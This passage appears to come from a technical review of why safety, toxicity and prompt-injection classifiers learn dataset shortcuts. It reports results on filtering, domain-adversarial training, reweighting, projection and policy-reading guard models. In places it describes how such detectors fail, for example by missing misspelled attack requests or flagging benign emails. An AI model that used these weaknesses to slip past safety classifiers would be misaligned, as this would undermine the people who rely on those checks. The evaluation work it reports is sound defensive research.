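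Le Bras and colleagues tested whether filtering the training data improves a classifier. They reduced SNLI from 550,000 examples to 182,000 and evaluated the classifier on HANS, a test in which the hypothesis borrows words from the premise but does not follow from it. Each of the three columns covers a different kind of borrowing.

| Training data | Same words | Unbroken run of words | Complete phrase or clause |
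|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4% | 28.2% | 21.7% |
| Random 182,000 examples | 56.6% | 19.6% | 13.8% |
| Filtered 182,000 examples | 94.1% | 46.3% | 38.5% |

The filtered data clearly reduced one shortcut but did not improve results on every test. On questions that require knowledge of the world, training on the random sample gave better results than training on the filtered one (56.4% against 53.9%). On photographs chosen to be difficult, filtering recovered only a little of the accuracy lost by discarding 60% of the ImageNet collection. An image classifier was right 10.4% of the time after training on a filtered 40% of the collection, 8.5% after training on a random 40%, and 20.6% after training on all of it.

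Results on toxic language are also less encouraging. In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on 86,000 tweets. It was 94% accurate overall but flagged 65% of the non-toxic tweets that contained swear words or similar language. The correlation between such words and the toxic label was 0.67 in the full training data and still 0.60 after AFLite had removed two thirds of the data.

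Another filter kept the examples that were hard for a model. It lowered the correlation to 0.58 but hardly reduced the false alarms on swear words. Keeping only the easy examples raised the correlation to 0.77, yet the resulting classifier produced fewer false alarms. Zhou and colleagues conclude that weakening an association in the data may not weaken it in the classifier.

Correcting the labels worked better than filtering. The classifier tended to flag harmless tweets in African American English. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3 translate tweets labelled toxic into English more typical of white Americans, and changed a tweet's label if a classifier classified the translation as harmless. A classifier trained on the new labels was less biased against the dialect. Filtering cannot correct a wrong label, and may keep the mislabelled tweet because its label is hard to predict.

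### How a filtered test can mislead

Filtering a test set is riskier, because it changes which mistakes are counted. Suppose 30 of 1,000 test prompts have wrong labels, and classifiers A and B each classify 93% of prompts correctly and make mistakes independently. A tester removes every prompt where A's output matches the label. About 96 prompts remain. A misclassified 68 of them and classified the other 28 correctly, but those 28 have wrong labels. The share of wrong labels rises from 3% to 29%. A now scores 0% and B about 68%, although they are equally accurate.

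AFLite has milder forms of the same problems, although it does not remove everything that one finished model gets right. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) applied it only to test sets, using each of 18 language models in turn as the filter. On MultiNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with one of the strongest models, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. When scores are that close together, rankings depend on a few examples, and the rankings changed with the choice of filter.

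A model usually fell several places in the ranking when the filter used the same pretrained model, and it never rose. Stronger filters also left more examples on which the original annotators had disagreed. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI down to 92,000 examples, the best model's accuracy dropped from 92.6% to 62.6%. Human accuracy also dropped, from 88.1% to 77.8%, so some of the model's drop must come from examples that are hard or ambiguous for people too.

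Tests that people write to fool a particular model have a similar bias. RoBERTa-large scored well below chance on the parts of one such dataset that people wrote to fool it, while most other models scored at about chance on those parts. Phang and colleagues suggest combining filters from several models, which could make the test fairer to each but would still select disputed examples.

A bag-of-words model is a safer choice than a guard model for filtering easy prompts out of a safety benchmark, because it doesn't put any one of the guard models being tested at a particular disadvantage. People then need to relabel the remaining prompts, and the tester should also publish the score on the full set. Otherwise readers may mistake the filtered score for an estimate of accuracy in use, which it can't be because real traffic contains easy prompts.

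### Adding real prompts

Real prompts do not contain the recurring patterns of a synthetic generator. McKenzie and colleagues found that their synthetically trained probes improved with a few labelled examples from the outside datasets. With enough of these examples, a probe outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B on the same datasets, and starting with synthetic data helped less.

The added examples came from the same datasets as the test examples, so the probe may have learned those datasets' artefacts along with more useful evidence. This is a problem for a vendor that sells one classifier to many companies, but it matters little to a company whose future prompts will come from the same source as the added examples. One of the outside datasets was also synthetic, so the experiment measures adaptation to new sources more than the value of real text.

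Adding real prompts to the training data can introduce a new shortcut. A company usually has many benign prompts in its log and hardly any harmful ones. If it adds the benign prompts to a synthetic training set, nearly all the harmful prompts will still be synthetic, so the classifier can learn to treat spelling mistakes and sentence fragments as signs that a prompt is benign. It might then miss an attacker's misspelled request. To prevent this, the company can keep synthetic prompts in the benign class too, and have people edit real benign prompts into harmful ones, leaving the mistakes in.

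Real prompts can guide the choice of synthetic ones even when there are too few to train on. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes selecting synthetic examples by their similarity to real data, so that the training set better represents the prompts the classifier will receive. If the real examples are mostly typical requests, though, this selection could discard examples of the unusual harms that the synthetic data was generated to cover.

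The best mixture also changes over time. Markov and colleagues found public datasets useful for a first version of their classifier, but warn that adding academic data may make the classifier worse once there is enough well-labelled production data.

### Domain-adversarial training at OpenAI

Instead of changing the examples, a developer can change what the classifier learns from them. Domain-adversarial training tries to make prompts from different sources look alike to the classifier. One part of the network turns text into a vector, a second part predicts the label from the vector, and a third, the critic, tries to tell the sources apart. The developer trains the first part to help the label predictor and defeat the critic. In the version that Markov and colleagues used, the first two parts minimise

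classification loss + λ × |average critic score on public text − average critic score on production text|

while the critic tries to make the difference as large as possible. The constant λ, which they set to 0.01, determines how much the difference counts. The production text needs no labels for this, so they could use 100,000 unlabelled production examples. The table shows how much the method changed the area under the precision-recall curve on production prompts, depending on the labelled data available.

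| Category | Public data only | Public and synthetic | Public, synthetic and production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | +0.032 | +0.019 | −0.004 |
| Hateful content | +0.074 | −0.075 | −0.025 |
| Violence | +0.039 | −0.001 | −0.007 |
| Harassment | +0.111 | +0.030 | +0.029 |
| Self-harm | +0.218 | +0.210 | +0.011 |
| Sexual content involving minors | +0.167 | −0.002 | +0.025 |
| Hateful threats | +0.250 | +0.007 | +0.003 |
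| Graphic violence | +0.288 | +0.414 | +0.090 |
| Average | +0.147 | +0.075 | +0.015 |

With only public labels, the method improved all eight categories and raised the average from 0.38 to 0.53. With labelled production examples, it added almost nothing to the average and made three categories slightly worse. Adding 60,000 labelled production prompts to the public and synthetic data helped more than the method did, raising the average from 0.46 to 0.71 with ordinary training.

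Some of the largest gains are in rare categories such as self-harm and graphic violence, where the scores may be very noisy. The smaller gains for sexual content and violence in the first column are probably more reliable. For hateful content, the method undid more than half of the improvement from the synthetic pairs, so combining remedies may not help even when each one works on its own.

### Reweighting, group-robust training and projection

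Reweighting changes how much each training example counts. If each prompt's weight is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of prompts in its dataset, every dataset has the same total influence. A prompt from Deepset, which supplies 546 prompts in Fomin's collection, then counts about 27 times as much as one from BIPIA, which supplies 15,000. Weights proportional to 1/√n are a compromise that lowers this ratio to about 5. Reweighting prevents one large source from dominating, but it cannot add malicious examples to the Enron emails, which are all benign.

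Group-robust training minimises the loss of the worst-performing group instead of the average loss. Suppose one classifier has losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 on three groups, and another has 0.5 on each. Ordinary training would select the first, whose average loss is 0.47, while group-robust training would select the second, whose worst loss is 0.5. The method works well if the shortcut gives wrong answers in some group. But if each group is a dataset with only one class, a classifier that recognises the dataset has a low loss in every group, so the training does not penalise it. Fomin makes a related point but does not test the method.

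A developer who can name the shortcut can also train two models together, one on only the suspect feature, such as a count of swear words, and the other on the full input. Because the first model already accounts for what the feature predicts, training pushes the second less strongly towards learning it. The developer discards the first model after training. Zhou and colleagues found that this method greatly reduced false alarms on tweets with swear words. However, it also lowered overall accuracy from 94.2% to 89.7% and raised false alarms on harmless mentions of minority groups from 10.2% to 14.0%.

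Projection removes information directly from a probe's input. The developer trains a classifier to identify the source, finds the directions u_1 to u_k that it relies on most, and subtracts each activation vector's component along them:

x_new = x − (u_1·x)u_1 − … − (u_k·x)u_k

The k directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. The safety probe then trains on x_new, which has no component along any of them.

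### Fomin's seven attempts

Fomin tried seven remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma, and measured the change in accuracy on held-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | +0.4 |
| Projecting out 16 source-identifying directions | −1.75 |
| Weights proportional to 1/n | −1.0 |
| Weights proportional to 1/√n | −0.5 |
| Equal weight for each category of attack | −0.8 |
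| Equal weight for harmful and benign prompts | 0.0 within each dataset, −0.1 overall |
| Setting 22 shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

None of them came close to closing the gap, which for Llama was 12.5 points of accuracy on the mixed datasets.

The averages hide large changes in both directions on individual datasets. Projection raised accuracy by 21.4 points on LLMail and lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Domain-adversarial training raised accuracy by 13 points on BIPIA and lowered it by 9 on Mosscap. A developer who tested either method on one favourable dataset would think that it worked.

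Fomin's explanation is that the directions that identify the source overlap with those that signal harm, so removing information about the source also damages information about harm. Two results support this. Projecting out 16 random directions instead changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, and the probe's weights lie partly along the source-identifying directions.

However, some of the overlap may come from the collection of datasets rather than from Llama. Eleven of the 17 datasets that Fomin held out contain only one class. A source classifier can tell Mosscap from Enron by the difference between attacks and harmless text, so some of its directions will signal harm. Domain-adversarial training has the same problem, because a network cannot make Mosscap and Enron look identical and still label one malicious and the other benign. Repeating the experiment on sources that all contain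 both classes would show how much of the overlap remains.

Fomin tuned the methods only moderately and does not rule out that some setting of domain-adversarial training might work. The experiments also used probes, which cannot change the activations they read. OpenAI trained the part of its model that produces the representation, so training could change it. OpenAI also trained on unlabelled text from the traffic it was adapting to, whereas Fomin's probes were trained without any data from the left-out dataset. These differences could explain why the same family of methods helped OpenAI's public-data model and did little for Fomin's probe, though the two studies also differ in their tasks and metrics.

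### Classifiers that read a policy

A general language model that applies a written policy to each prompt needs no labelled training set, so it cannot learn that set's artefacts. It may have other shortcuts from its earlier training, such as a tendency to classify prompts as harmful because they contain alarming words. Fine-tuned guard models fall in between because they take a policy as input but also learn one from their training examples.

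Some indirect evidence favours general models. In the comparison by McKenzie and colleagues, prompted versions of Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B had higher average AUCs on outside datasets than probes trained only on synthetic data. But the researchers gave these models a short instruction rather than a detailed policy, and did not have them reason in writing. Instead, they compared the probabilities of two continuations, one calling the conversation high-stakes and the other low-stakes. The large models also needed a lot of compute, and the smaller prompted ones did not have the same AUC advantage.

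Fomin's results with Llama-3.1-8B as a judge are less favourable. The wording that caught 93% of indirect injections also flagged 91.1% of harmless emails from BIPIA and 40.6% of ordinary prompts from OpenOrca. A judge that flags nearly every email is not separating attacks from harmless text, even though it was not trained on BIPIA. Fomin also asked the model to reason step by step, but on attacks the output ended before it reached a verdict. Larger and newer models may well avoid that failure.

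Kang and colleagues compared 19 classifiers on their POLY-GUARD benchmark. LLM Guard, which uses GPT-4o, had the highest F1 in all three groups of social-media prompts. On workplace prompts, the 5-billion-parameter Granite Guardian beat it by about 13 points, and in finance the 3-billion-parameter version had an F1 of 90.4, against 85.9 for LLM Guard. Granite Guardian may judge such requests better, or its synthetic training data may share a style with the benchmark, and the scores alone cannot show which.

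Developers can also reintroduce artefacts through the classifier's instructions. If they try 50 wordings of a policy on one benchmark and keep the one that scores highest, that wording may fit the benchmark's artefacts, much as a trained classifier's weights would. They should choose the wording using prompts from one set of sources and report the score on prompts from others.

A more direct test keeps the prompt the same and changes the policy. A question about the dose of a painkiller should pass under a pharmacy's policy and fail under one that forbids all medical questions. No artefact in the prompt's wording can produce this change of verdict, because the wording is the same in both cases. Repeating the test with a few hundred prompts would show how often the classifier follows the policy and how often it gives the same verdict under both policies.
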